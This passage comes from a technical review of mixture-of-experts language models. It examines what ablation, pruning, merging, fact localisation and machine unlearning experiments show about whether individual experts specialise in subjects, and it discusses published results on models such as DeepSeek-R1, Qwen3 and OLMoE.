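These numbers support only limited conclusions, because Engmann and colleagues changed one layer at a time, at one token position, and left the rest of the model running normally. They tested six of the 16 layers, with 500 positions for each figure. In layer 7, removing seven experts seemed to do slightly less harm than removing six, which is probably noise.

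The damage also varied widely between positions, which the averages conceal. In the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at half of the positions. At the worst-affected 5 per cent, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell to about a fourteenth of its former value or lower. An expert with a narrow speciality would produce this pattern, because it would matter for only a few tokens, but so would many other arrangements. The averages don't show whether the badly affected tokens had a subject in common.

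### A few experts that every subject needs

Some experts matter far more than others. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found three such experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Skipping these three raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while skipping three experts picked at random raised it only to 8.71.

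The model's score on school mathematics fell from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent, and on a general exam from 77.8 to 56.0. When it had to write out long chains of reasoning, its score on competition mathematics fell from 80 per cent to zero, and it tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, lowered its average score on five hard tests from 75.6 to 1.8 per cent.

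Su and colleagues trace the damage to the first token of the text. In the layers that contain super experts, the router gives those experts very high scores for that token, and their output for it contains a few enormous numbers. The residual stream carries these numbers through nearly all the later layers, where they affect attention. Attention is computed by many units called heads, each of which divides its attention among the tokens so far in shares that add up to 1. Because the shares must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is called an "attention sink". When the super experts were removed, the enormous numbers disappeared and the attention going to the first token fell by about 90 per cent. That attention goes instead to other tokens, including ones the head would normally ignore.

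Skipping the experts directly removed the large numbers, so the link between the two is secure. The claim that accuracy fell because the sinks were missing rests partly on earlier research, which found that models also perform badly when their sinks are disrupted or when the counterparts of super experts are removed.

The same experts stood out on English web pages, Chinese exams, mathematics and code, both before and after the model was trained to follow instructions. The model needs them for almost every task, so they fail the specificity test as badly as attention would. Testing only school mathematics and easy science questions could still have made them look like mathematics experts, because the science score fell by only 3 points. Answer length more likely explains the difference, since one bad step can ruin a long solution, whereas a multiple-choice question needs a single judgement.

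Counting how often the router picks an expert could easily miss a super expert, since a super expert is vital for one token in each text. The audit by Engmann and colleagues was also unlikely to find any, because it tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and Su and colleagues located that model's super experts in layers 3 and 4.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A model that does well without an expert may still use that expert when it is present. Another component may already supply the same information (redundancy), or may change what it does once the expert is removed (self-repair).

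Suppose the right word scores 6 points higher than the next-highest word, and that an expert in layer 5 supplies 2 of those points and a component in layer 9 supplies 1. If removing the expert's output causes the layer-9 component to supply 2.5 points instead, the lead falls only to 5.5. The ablation then suggests that the expert contributed half a point, although it supplied 2 in the intact model.

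In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a language model without experts also compensated for missing parts. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model had not been trained with parts missing, so it is not obvious why it learned to compensate.

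In a mixture-of-experts model, later routers can also compensate for a removed expert by choosing different experts. The OLMoE results are consistent with compensation by later layers, since the last layer, which has none after it, was the most sensitive to removal. But zeroing one expert in the last layer also moved the residual stream 41 times as far as zeroing one in the first layer, which could explain much of the difference in sensitivity without any compensation.

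Redundancy also means that the effects of separate ablations can't be added up. If two experts can each recognise chemical formulas, removing either might raise the loss by 0.05 nats, while removing both raises it by 1.5. Both would look nearly useless in an audit that removed one expert at a time, and an engineer who then deleted both would lose the ability. Only the loss after all the removals matters for saving memory, but the single ablations would mislead anyone trying to find where the model recognises formulas.

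In 2024, DeepSeek researchers tried to measure redundancy among the experts in DeepSeekMoE, an early model with small experts and a shared expert. For each token, they barred some of the highest-scoring experts and let the model choose from the rest. Its loss rose faster than that of a more conventional mixture-of-experts model with similar performance, which they took as a sign that its experts were less interchangeable. Loss also rose sharply when they replaced the shared expert with an extra routed one. Barring experts shows how well others can replace them, but not whether each one handles a single subject.

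### Turning experts up and down

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, changed the influence of experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE without removing them. They distinguished two kinds of expert. The router picks a "domain expert" often and decisively for one kind of text. A small change in the router's score for a "driver expert" greatly changes the model's predictions. The two groups can overlap.

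Hu and colleagues found that multiplying the scores of domain experts by a factor such as 1.2 raised accuracy by an average of 2.08 per cent, and doing the same for driver experts raised it by 3.00 per cent. Factors below 1 lowered accuracy by more than these gains. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, weakening the domain experts lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 60.8 per cent to 55.6, and weakening the driver experts lowered it to 51.5. Weakening the driver experts also did more harm in Qwen-MoE. In Mixtral, weakening the domain experts did slightly more harm, lowering accuracy from 51.4 per cent to 43.1, compared with 44.1 for the driver experts. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the driver experts as having the larger effect.

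In two of the three models, the experts most strongly associated with a domain were not the ones that mattered most for it. The method is crude, since multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it. The measure of a domain expert is also weak because, like Do and colleagues' score, it can select an expert that is used heavily in every domain.

### Deleting half the experts

When engineers delete experts to save memory, they remove them from every layer at once, for all tokens, and the router must choose from those that remain. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) distinguishes three cases for each token: all, some or none of the experts it would have used remain. The second case is by far the most common. If an engineer randomly deletes half of the 128 experts in a layer, and the router would have picked eight, all eight remain only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Almost every token therefore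 gets substitutes in almost every layer.

Even so, carefully chosen experts can be deleted with little loss in performance. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the 256 routed experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, making a separate selection for each of several domains. They chose which experts to delete using 25 examples from the domain, together with the model's own answers. Across eight tests, from competition mathematics to medical exams, the pruned models scored 66.6 on average and the full model 67.2. A pruned model fits on one machine with eight graphics processors and processes text three times as fast as the full model given the same amount of hardware.

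Such a result has two possible explanations. One is redundancy, meaning the experts are so interchangeable that most choices of which half to keep would work. The other is localisation, meaning the deleted experts served subjects that the test didn't cover.

The same model averaged 17.4 with a random half of its experts, which seems to rule out general redundancy. But some experts can also matter more than others to every subject. DeepSeek-R1 has ten super experts, and a random half would include all ten only about once in a thousand tries. A method that kept those ten and chose the rest at random might easily beat random deletion without finding any mathematics or medicine experts.

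### Choosing which experts to keep

Dong and colleagues score each expert by adding up, over all tokens in the calibration data,

*g* × ‖*E*(*x*)‖ × (1 − similarity)

The first two factors together give the size of the expert's contribution. The similarity compares the direction of the residual stream before and after the routed experts add their outputs, so tokens whose vectors hardly change have little effect on the ranking. The average score was 31.6 when the researchers ranked experts only by how often they ran, and 56.5 when they used the total routing weight.

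*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) also uses *g*‖*E*(*x*)‖, but averages it over only the tokens that the expert processes. Suppose one expert runs on 1 per cent of tokens with an average contribution of 5, and another runs on 20 per cent with an average of 0.5. Summing over all tokens ranks the second expert higher, at 0.10 per token against 0.05. REAP scores the first ten times as high as the second, because removing it would do more damage on the tokens that use it.

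Deleting half of the experts in this way lowered Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on coding tests from 63.6 to 61.9 per cent, and that of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, from 63.1 to 62.4. Deleting the least frequently used experts instead lowered the scores to 1.0 and 5.6 per cent, respectively. This collapse would be expected if the deleted experts included some super experts, but the loss of other rarely used but important experts could also explain it.

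These results seem to contradict Engmann and colleagues, who suggest that pruning works because early layers are so redundant that any way of choosing which experts to remove would work. Their explanation is plausible when a single expert is removed from one layer, but when half the experts in every layer are removed, the choice determines whether the model still works. A pruning method also only has to identify experts that contribute little over many thousands of tokens, not which of eight active experts matters most for a given token.

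### What the calibration data decides

In DeepSeek-R1, the text an engineer uses to choose which experts to keep makes a very large difference, so pruning does not merely spare the experts that matter for everything. The table combines several of Dong and colleagues' experiments.

| Experts kept in each layer | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
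| All 256 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| 128 chosen with mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| 128 chosen with coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| 128 chosen with science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| 128 chosen with general web text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| 128 chosen at random | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 |

Each half works best on the subject used to choose it, which is evidence of localisation. The web-text half is perhaps stronger evidence, as it did worse than a random half on all three tests. Super experts can't explain that, because they stand out on any kind of text, so the method should have kept them. Choosing experts for ordinary web pages must have removed more of the experts that hard problems require than a random choice would. Similarly, a random half scored 57.7 per cent on medical exam questions, while the half chosen with mathematics scored 46.4 and the half chosen with coding 41.8.

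The table also shows that some experts help with more than one subject. Using mathematics data to choose which half of the experts to keep, instead of choosing at random, raised the mathematics score by 71 points. Using coding data raised it by 30 and science data by 56, although neither set included any competition mathematics. Between two-fifths and four-fifths of the benefit therefore came from keeping experts that help with several kinds of hard problem. Science seems to share less with the other subjects. Choosing experts using science data raised the science score by 35 points, while using mathematics data raised it by 12 and coding data by 5.

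These halves may be separated by something other than subject. The science test is multiple-choice and the other two are not, so the format could partly explain why science stands apart. Dong and colleagues also tried choosing experts with mathematical text of the kind used in pre-training. The resulting half scored 29.3 on the mathematics test, against 79.2 when they used problems with the model's own solutions and 66.0 when they used the problems alone. If the model had a fixed set of mathematics experts, they should have been able to identify it with any of the three kinds of text. The successful halves seem to preserve something closer to the experts this model uses while solving competition problems.

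Within that narrower category, the choice of experts is stable. On coding problems, five examples identified over 90 per cent of the experts chosen using a much larger sample. The sets chosen using four different mathematics competitions overlapped by at least 84 per cent, whereas random halves would overlap by 50 per cent.

Lasby and colleagues found the same dependence on calibration data. Models pruned using general web text did badly at coding, and some scored zero. When calibrated with code instead, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost only 1.7 points on coding tests after half its experts were removed, but it lost 21.8 points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense. Calibrating with web text improved those multiple-choice scores only slightly. General knowledge may depend on more than half of the model's experts. If so, the experts are less redundant than the coding results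 alone would suggest.

In a large enough model, one half of the experts can still serve many purposes. When Dong and colleagues averaged the scores from all their domains to choose a single set of experts to keep, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 61.5 on the eight tests. General redundancy would explain this, but the deleted half may also have held abilities that none of the tests measured, such as writing fiction or translating Finnish.

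### Merging experts and pruning neurons

If experts were near-copies of each other, an engineer could merge them instead of deleting any. Lasby and colleagues work out what that costs. A merged pair of experts, *i* and *j*, receives the sum of their two weights, but it has to blend their work in a fixed proportion α, while the original router could vary the proportion *r* from token to token. The squared error for a token is

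(*g*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ)² × (*r* − α)² × ‖*E*ᵢ(*x*) − *E*ⱼ(*x*)‖²

Merging two experts need not add error if the router always blends them in the same proportion, or if they compute the same thing. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that experts are linear, but the practical results agree with it. When the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B were merged to half their number, the model scored 36 or 40 per cent on coding, depending on the merging method, compared with 54 per cent when REAP pruned them instead. The experts that pruning removes are evidently not just copies of the ones it keeps.

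Merging can also cause damage for a reason unrelated to what the experts do. The neurons inside an expert have no fixed order, so neuron 12 of one expert may have nothing to do with neuron 12 of another, and averaging the two can spoil both. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, avoid this by moving each neuron from the deleted experts to the surviving expert that contains the most similar neuron. They discard neurons with no close match, then combine similar neurons within each surviving expert to bring it back to size.

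Mixtral with four of its eight experts per layer averaged 70.8 per cent on nine multiple-choice tests after this treatment, compared with 65.7 for an earlier method that only deletes experts and 80.9 for the full model. Qwen2-57B, which has 64 smaller experts per layer, scored 83.6 with half of them, compared with 70.7 for plain deletion and 86.1 for the full model. These results required no retraining. The methods also chose different experts to delete, so moving the neurons may not account for the whole improvement. But a neuron can evidently be useful inside an expert it never trained with, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each expert is an indivisible unit.

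Other methods keep every expert but remove some of its neurons. Zhou and colleagues chose which neurons to delete using the importance scores from their mapping of neurons by domain. One advantage is that every expert the router chooses in a layer still exists in a narrower form, so none needs a substitute. With calibration text from eleven domains, six models retained between 91 and 98 per cent of their original performance when three-quarters of the neurons were kept, and between 61 and 88 per cent when half were kept.

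They compared this with the method of *Less is MoE* (2026), which ranks neurons by how sensitive the loss is to them and calibrates on a single domain, either school mathematics or short programming problems. On eleven varied tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its neurons removed averaged 29 per cent under that method and 53 per cent under their own, compared with 78 per cent for the full model. The comparison is rather unfair, because *Less is MoE* aims to produce specialist models and the tests measured general ability. But the low score is further evidence that a model reduced to the half of its neurons chosen for one domain does badly on others.

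REAP, which removes whole experts, did better than either, with an average of 61. So neurons are not always the better unit for pruning, even though domains correspond more closely to neurons than to experts. With a quarter of the capacity removed from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the best neuron method did better, scoring 72 against REAP's 69. REAP's losses were mainly on knowledge questions in English and Chinese.

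The calibration data mattered as much for pruning neurons as for pruning experts. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated on all eleven domains, the halved Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 4 per cent of a set of short Python problems. When they used only the five domains in which the model writes out its answers, it solved 67 per cent, but its retention on multiple-choice questions fell from over 90 to 80 per cent. The original model had the programming ability, and pruning with all eleven domains removed it because neurons for other domains filled the available places.

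### Keeping an ability and removing one

Specialised pruning comes close to meeting the sufficiency test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.8 on competition mathematics with only 64 of its 256 routed experts per layer, compared with 77.1 with all of them. But performance collapsed in the standard model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained for comparison with EMO when they kept only a small subset of its experts. The 64 experts kept in DeepSeek-R1 are enough for mathematics, but they are not all mathematics experts, because they also handle whatever general processing the task requires.

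Dong and colleagues also tested whether the experts for a subject are necessary. They ranked the experts in each layer separately for mathematics, coding and science. Then, for one subject at a time, they removed the experts that were in the top 128 for that subject but for neither of the others. Removing the mathematics experts lowered the model's score on competition mathematics from 77.1 to 67.3. Removing the coding experts lowered the coding score from 63.3 to 55.7, and removing the science experts lowered the science score from 70.9 to 59.1. In all three cases, the scores on the other two subjects changed by less than 2.5 points, and some rose.

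This is the clearest sign of specificity in any of these studies. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a drop of 10 points is only three problems, but the same pattern appeared in all three subjects. The removed experts were still far from necessary. DeepSeek-R1 could solve two-thirds of the competition problems without any of the experts exclusive to mathematics. The removals spared every expert that ranked highly for two subjects, and those experts, with whatever substitutes the router found, were enough to preserve most of each ability.

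## Attempts to remove one chosen fact or ability

Removing the experts that DeepSeek-R1 used only for mathematics lowered its score on competition problems by about ten points. Other researchers have tried to remove one thing completely, such as a fact, the ability to write code or the contents of a novel. A successful removal would have to pass all three tests of necessity, specificity and durability.

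### Finding the experts behind one fact

Language models often answer a factual question correctly in some languages but not in others. A model might correctly name *Homo habilis* as the first species associated with stone tools when asked in Romanian, but give a wrong answer in Bengali. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, use these differences to search for the experts involved in recalling individual facts. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B hundreds of short factual questions, each in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that received more routing weight in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it did not.

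The researchers took several steps to exclude experts that do more general work. They ignored the first and last few layers, which mostly handle surface features of the language. They also excluded experts that ranked among the most heavily weighted for more than 5 per cent of the questions, and subtracted each expert's average weight in each language. A rank test then compared each expert's weights in the right and wrong languages. At the usual 5 per cent cutoff, chance alone would have produced about 200 candidates per question in GLM-4.5-Air, so the researchers also required a minimum difference in weight. They kept at most 25 experts for each question.

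To test the candidate experts, they blocked all the experts found for a question at once, let the router choose substitutes, and asked the question again in every language. They compared the results with those from blocking the experts found for a different question and from blocking the same number of random experts.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 381 | 325 |
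| Average number of experts barred | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost, barring the question's own experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost, barring another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, barring random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions then answered correctly in no language | 69 (18%) | 38 (12%) |

Disabling about 0.3 per cent of the experts removed a third to a half of the correct answers, even though other experts ran in their place. Engmann and colleagues had found no routing statistic that reliably predicted which expert mattered for a token. Comparing successes with failures on the same question seems much more informative than measuring how active an expert is.

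The comparison with other questions' experts is good evidence that the identified experts are specific, at least between one fact and another. One of the three collections contained only prehistory questions. In GLM-4.5-Air, barring a prehistory question's own experts removed 47.5 per cent of the correct answers, while barring another question's experts removed 8.0 per cent. If Bandarkar and colleagues paired questions within each collection, as their separate results suggest, the experts they found were not general prehistory experts. They report that most of the experts identified for a question were unique to it, and that these experts were spread across many layers.

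The model may still store the fact somewhere other than in these experts. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that an expert could support some other step in retrieving it. The routing averages also covered both the question and the model's answer, so some of the experts may have handled the words "Homo habilis" once the model had begun to write them. The random experts are a rather weak control, because many of them would rarely have run on the question anyway. A stricter control would bar experts that ran just as much but had similar routing weights in the right and wrong languages.

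### Facts with more than one route

Only 18 per cent of the questions became unanswerable in every language, and this figure probably overstates how often a well-known fact can be removed. GLM-4.5-Air had originally answered each question correctly in about ten languages on average, but it must have answered some correctly in far fewer. If each correct answer had an independent 48 per cent chance of being lost, a fact known in two languages would be lost in both 23 per cent of the time, while a fact known in ten would be lost in all of them less than once in a thousand times. Bandarkar and colleagues found that barring experts was markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of languages.

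The method also doesn't work for a fact that the model knows in every language, because there are no failures to compare. The most familiar facts, such as the capital of France, are therefore the least likely to be included, and they may also be stored the most redundantly.

In 3.9 per cent of cases, GLM-4.5-Air answered a question wrongly before experts were barred and correctly afterwards. This rate was about twice the usual variation between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the model reached the correct answer by another route, and that the same probably happened unnoticed on questions it answered correctly both times.

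Raising the candidate experts' router scores, so that the model used them more often, didn't help it answer questions it had got wrong. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the experts are necessary but not sufficient, because they depend on information from earlier parts of the model. However, fewer than half of the answers disappeared, and the experts were necessary only for those.

### Removing the neurons for a whole subject

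An ability such as programming is much broader than a fact. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models need the neurons that rank highest for a subject. They ranked routed neurons by the importance score from their study of neurons and domains, then zeroed the top 10 per cent for one group of texts at a time, in every layer of six models. They left the routers and all the experts in place.

With the code neurons removed, no model scored above 0.4 per cent on either of two programming tests. With the mathematics neurons removed, no model scored above 1.1 per cent on school mathematics or 7.6 per cent on harder problems. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, including results for other ways of choosing which neurons to remove. Where the last column has two figures, the first is for neurons chosen with free text and the second for neurons chosen with multiple-choice questions.

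| Test | Full model | Least important 10% removed | Random 10% removed | Random 25% removed | Top 10% for the subject removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (HumanEval) | 87.2 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 14.1 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 83.4 | 83.0 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 29.7; 26.8 |
| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 36.0; 41.8 |
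| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 77.6 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 34.4; 37.9 |

Which neurons are removed matters far more than how many. Across all six models, removing a subject's top neurons did more damage than removing a random 10 per cent in 94 of 96 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Qwen1.5-MoE on the medical questions, which are answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The full model answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions and scored 14.6 per cent. Removing its medical neurons raised the score to 35.4 or 46.4 per cent, because the model switched to other answers that happened to be right more often.

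These results show that each set of neurons is necessary for its subject, but not whether removing it leaves other abilities intact. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the subject they had removed. A model without its code neurons would score zero on the programming tests whether it was still good at medicine or could no longer write a coherent sentence.

Removing a random quarter of the neurons cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on Python problems to 0.6 per cent, but the model kept most of its ability on the multiple-choice exams. General damage can evidently make scores collapse on tests that require a long written answer.

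The top neurons for code are also likely to include many that the model needs for everything. When Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each group, 28 to 40 per cent of a group's neurons were exclusive to it, and at 12.5 per cent only 19 to 25 per cent were. The sets they zeroed held 10 per cent, so somewhere between 60 and 81 per cent of those neurons also ranked highly for at least one other group, though some would have been shared only between two formats of the same subject. The importance score also favours neurons with very large outputs, so the sets may well include neurons in the super experts that keep attention working on any text.

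A more informative experiment would zero only the neurons exclusive to code and then run every test. Dong and colleagues did something similar with whole experts and found specific but much smaller losses.

Even if the neuron sets turned out to be specific, they would not correspond to experts. With 12.5 per cent of neurons selected, the tenth of experts with the most of a group's neurons held 36 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the model, and the rest were scattered through the other experts. Deleting whole experts to remove the code neurons would therefore remove many neurons that serve other subjects, or leave a large share of the code neurons behind.

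### Abilities that depend on attention heads

Some abilities also seem to depend on a handful of attention heads, which process every token regardless of which experts the router picks. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for such heads in six models without experts, each with 512 to 1,920 heads.

Zeroing heads one at a time would have taken hundreds of trials per task. Instead, Bair and colleagues zeroed many random groups of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and fitted the equation

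accuracy ≈ β₀ + Σ *x*ⱼ

where β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, *x*ⱼ is the effect of removing head *j*, and the sum covers the heads in the removed group. The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most of the effects are zero. With as few as 100 trials, this gave a usable list of the heads that mattered most for a task. The equation assumes that the effects of separate removals add up, so it could miss heads that back each other up.

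Zeroing the five heads that ranked highest for school mathematics lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score in that subject by 60.5 points, but its average on four general tests by only 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the losses were 40.6 and 1.0 points. Zeroing the same heads also lowered the Llama model's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. That test was multiple-choice, like the general ones, so a failure to write long answers can't explain why the model lost so much more on arithmetic. This is stronger evidence than the neuron experiment that the zeroed components are specific to one ability.

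Two heads accounted for 35 of the Llama model's 40.6 points. Earlier research had identified both and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Removing them presumably stops later parts of the model from receiving the right numbers, even if those parts can still add. Like the experts behind facts, the heads were necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary trials, the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the mathematics heads but removed most of the others.

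Some abilities were harder to isolate. The drop in programming test scores ranged from 7 points in the smallest Llama model to 49 in the smallest Qwen model. Some heads in the first two layers were vital for nearly everything, and removing one of them made the larger Llama model repeat itself. Bair and colleagues also found no small set of heads in that model that accounted for most of its knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security. Broad factual knowledge may be more spread out than a procedure such as arithmetic.

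Bair and colleagues didn't test any mixture-of-experts models, so these models may not have equally specific attention heads. But they do use the same kind of attention. If arithmetic in such a model depends on two attention heads, a search limited to experts will miss them, and the "arithmetic experts" it finds may only process those heads' output.

### Training a model to forget

Machine unlearning trains a model to do badly on chosen material, without deleting any components. It adjusts the parameters to raise the model's loss on a "forget set" of texts about the target while keeping the loss low on a "retain set" of other texts. In principle, it can remove one subject from an expert that handles several.

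Unlearning has worked worse in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried four standard methods on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The simplest method, which only raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on that test from 41.9 to 29.5 per cent, near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But it also lowered the model's score on a general exam from 59.8 to 33.9 per cent.

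Zhuang and colleagues explain this by a shift in routing. As unlearning proceeded, the models used fewer and fewer of the experts that had originally processed the forget set. Suppose a model sends questions about viruses to expert 5. Training can raise the loss on those questions by changing what expert 5 has learned, or by sending them to expert 40, which contains little knowledge about viruses. In the second case, the knowledge remains in expert 5, and further training damages expert 40, which is needed for other tasks.

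Freezing the routers didn't prevent this, because changes to the experts in earlier layers still alter the vectors that later routers read.

Zhuang and colleagues' remedy, SEUF, picks the expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget set and trains only that expert and its router. An added penalty encourages the router to keep selecting that expert. The table compares SEUF with standard RMU, an unlearning method that shifts the model's internal vectors away from their usual values on the forget set. It also includes a version that trains a randomly chosen expert.

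| Version of RMU | Qwen1.5-MoE, hazardous knowledge | Qwen1.5-MoE, general exam | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, hazardous knowledge | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Standard version | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| With SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| Random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

SEUF preserved much more of the models' general ability while changing only about 0.06 per cent of the parameters. However, its results for random experts are evidence against the hazardous knowledge being in one expert. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training a random expert reduced the score on hazardous knowledge slightly more than training the selected one. Training the selected expert worked better on this test in Qwen1.5-MoE, and on a second test of forgetting in both models.

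SEUF's success shows that changing one expert can suppress a subject, but not that the subject was stored there. Training can make an expert add something to the residual stream that disrupts the answer, even if the expert doesn't contain the knowledge.

Earlier work on ordinary models found a similar gap between locating a fact and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether finding where a model holds a fact identifies the best place to edit it. According to Bair and colleagues' summary, editing the located parameters is not always the most effective way to change the model's behaviour. A successful edit is also poor evidence of where the fact is held, because an edit in one place can override information that comes from another.

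### One expert or several

Zhuang and colleagues found that training more experts to forget did more harm to the model's general performance. At a similar level of forgetting, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.0 per cent on the general exam after they trained one expert, 46.5 after six in the same layer, and 25.7 after six in different layers. They concluded that training one expert is best. Researchers in two later studies disagree, because the material to be forgotten normally passes through several experts.

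Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, offer an explanation for the extra damage. A common form of unlearning subtracts the loss on the forget set from λ times the loss on the retain set, where λ sets how strongly training protects other abilities. For any one expert, the gradient (the direction in which this combined loss rises fastest) is

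−*p*ᶠ*g*ᶠ + λ*p*ʳ*g*ʳ

Here *p*ᶠ and *p*ʳ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that the expert processes, and *g*ᶠ and *g*ʳ are the average gradients from those tokens. Retained text does not directly protect an expert that never processes it.

Suppose an expert processes 40 per cent of the forget tokens but only 2 per cent of the retain tokens. If λ is 1, forgetting gets twenty times as much weight as preserving for this expert. Raising λ to 20 would balance the two. But an expert that processes 40 per cent of both would then get twenty times as much weight on preserving as on forgetting, and might hardly forget anything. Xie and colleagues found many experts that processed a much larger share of the forget tokens than of the retain tokens when they used texts about hazardous subjects as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

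The TRACE method trains all the experts that process an unusually large share of the forget set. It gives extra weight to retained tokens that pass through those experts, to protect each one better. Its reported general performance is 9 per cent better than that of the best earlier method at a similar level of forgetting. The damage that Zhuang and colleagues saw when they trained several experts may therefore have come partly from unsuitable retained text.

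Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, restrict the router instead. If Δ*w*ⱼ is the change that training makes to expert *j*'s router vector, they require for each retained token *x* that

Δ*w*ⱼ · *x* = 0 if the router originally chose expert *j*; otherwise, Δ*w*ⱼ · *x* is at most the gap between expert *j*'s score and the lowest score among the chosen experts.

The chosen experts then keep their scores, and no other expert can outscore them. Training can change every expert's parameters but has much less freedom to change which experts are chosen. Enforcing the rule for every retained token would take too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues approximate it. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap between the experts chosen for retained text before and after unlearning was as low as 0.21 with existing methods and at least 0.94 with GRIP.

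### Whether forgotten material comes back

If unlearning only reroutes questions, restoring the old routes should bring the answers back. Zhu and colleagues tested this by making the unlearned models use their original experts. The recovery rate was 11 per cent with earlier methods and 3 per cent with GRIP. So some knowledge had survived in experts that the router no longer chose, and GRIP left less of it. The low rate for earlier methods also suggests that rerouting only partly explains the forgetting. But the original experts would have received altered vectors from earlier layers, so they may have held more knowledge than this test could recover.

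Zhuang and colleagues used a different test, with a program that searched for wording that would make the unlearned model answer. It optimised 400 prompts for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the score on the forgotten material stayed at 1 per cent. The selected expert also remained the router's first choice. These results are reassuring about users who can only change the prompt, but they are weak evidence about anyone who can change the parameters.

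Neither test included retraining, which a full test of durability requires. A suitable test would briefly train the altered model on related text that doesn't contain the exam answers. If the exam score recovered anyway, the answers must have survived somewhere in the model.

If the retraining text did contain the answers, the researcher would need a comparison model that had never seen the forgotten material. Zhu and colleagues treat such a model as the ideal result of unlearning, but building one means repeating the original training without the forget set. For a large model, unlearning is supposed to avoid exactly this retraining. The comparison is practical for models small enough to train twice.

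## Models trained so that groups of experts can be used or removed separately

Deleting experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model tends to weaken an ability without removing it, which is unsurprising because developers do not design these models to have removable parts. Some researchers instead train models so that a group of experts works without the others, or so that deleting the group removes one ability. Their designs vary in how much structure people impose, from assigning every text to a module to letting the model form its own groups.

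### One module for each collection of text

The simplest way to make an expert specialise in a subject is to train it only on that subject. DEMix (2021) gave each labelled domain its own experts. In Branch-Train-MiX (2024), developers train several copies of one model, each on a different domain, then combine them into a mixture-of-experts model. The copies' feed-forward networks become the experts, and the copies' attention layers are averaged. As Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlexOlmo*, Branch-Train-MiX finishes by training the combined model on all the data. Any expert can then learn from any domain, so deleting the mathematics expert may leave behind some of what the model learned from the mathematics texts.

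FlexOlmo avoids that last step. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data, and to withdraw later. Shi and colleagues started with an ordinary model of 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner converts it into a mixture-of-experts model with two experts per layer, both copies of the public feed-forward network. The owner then trains one copy on their data, while the other copy and the attention layers stay fixed. This produces a module of 32 experts, one per layer, that works alongside the public ones.

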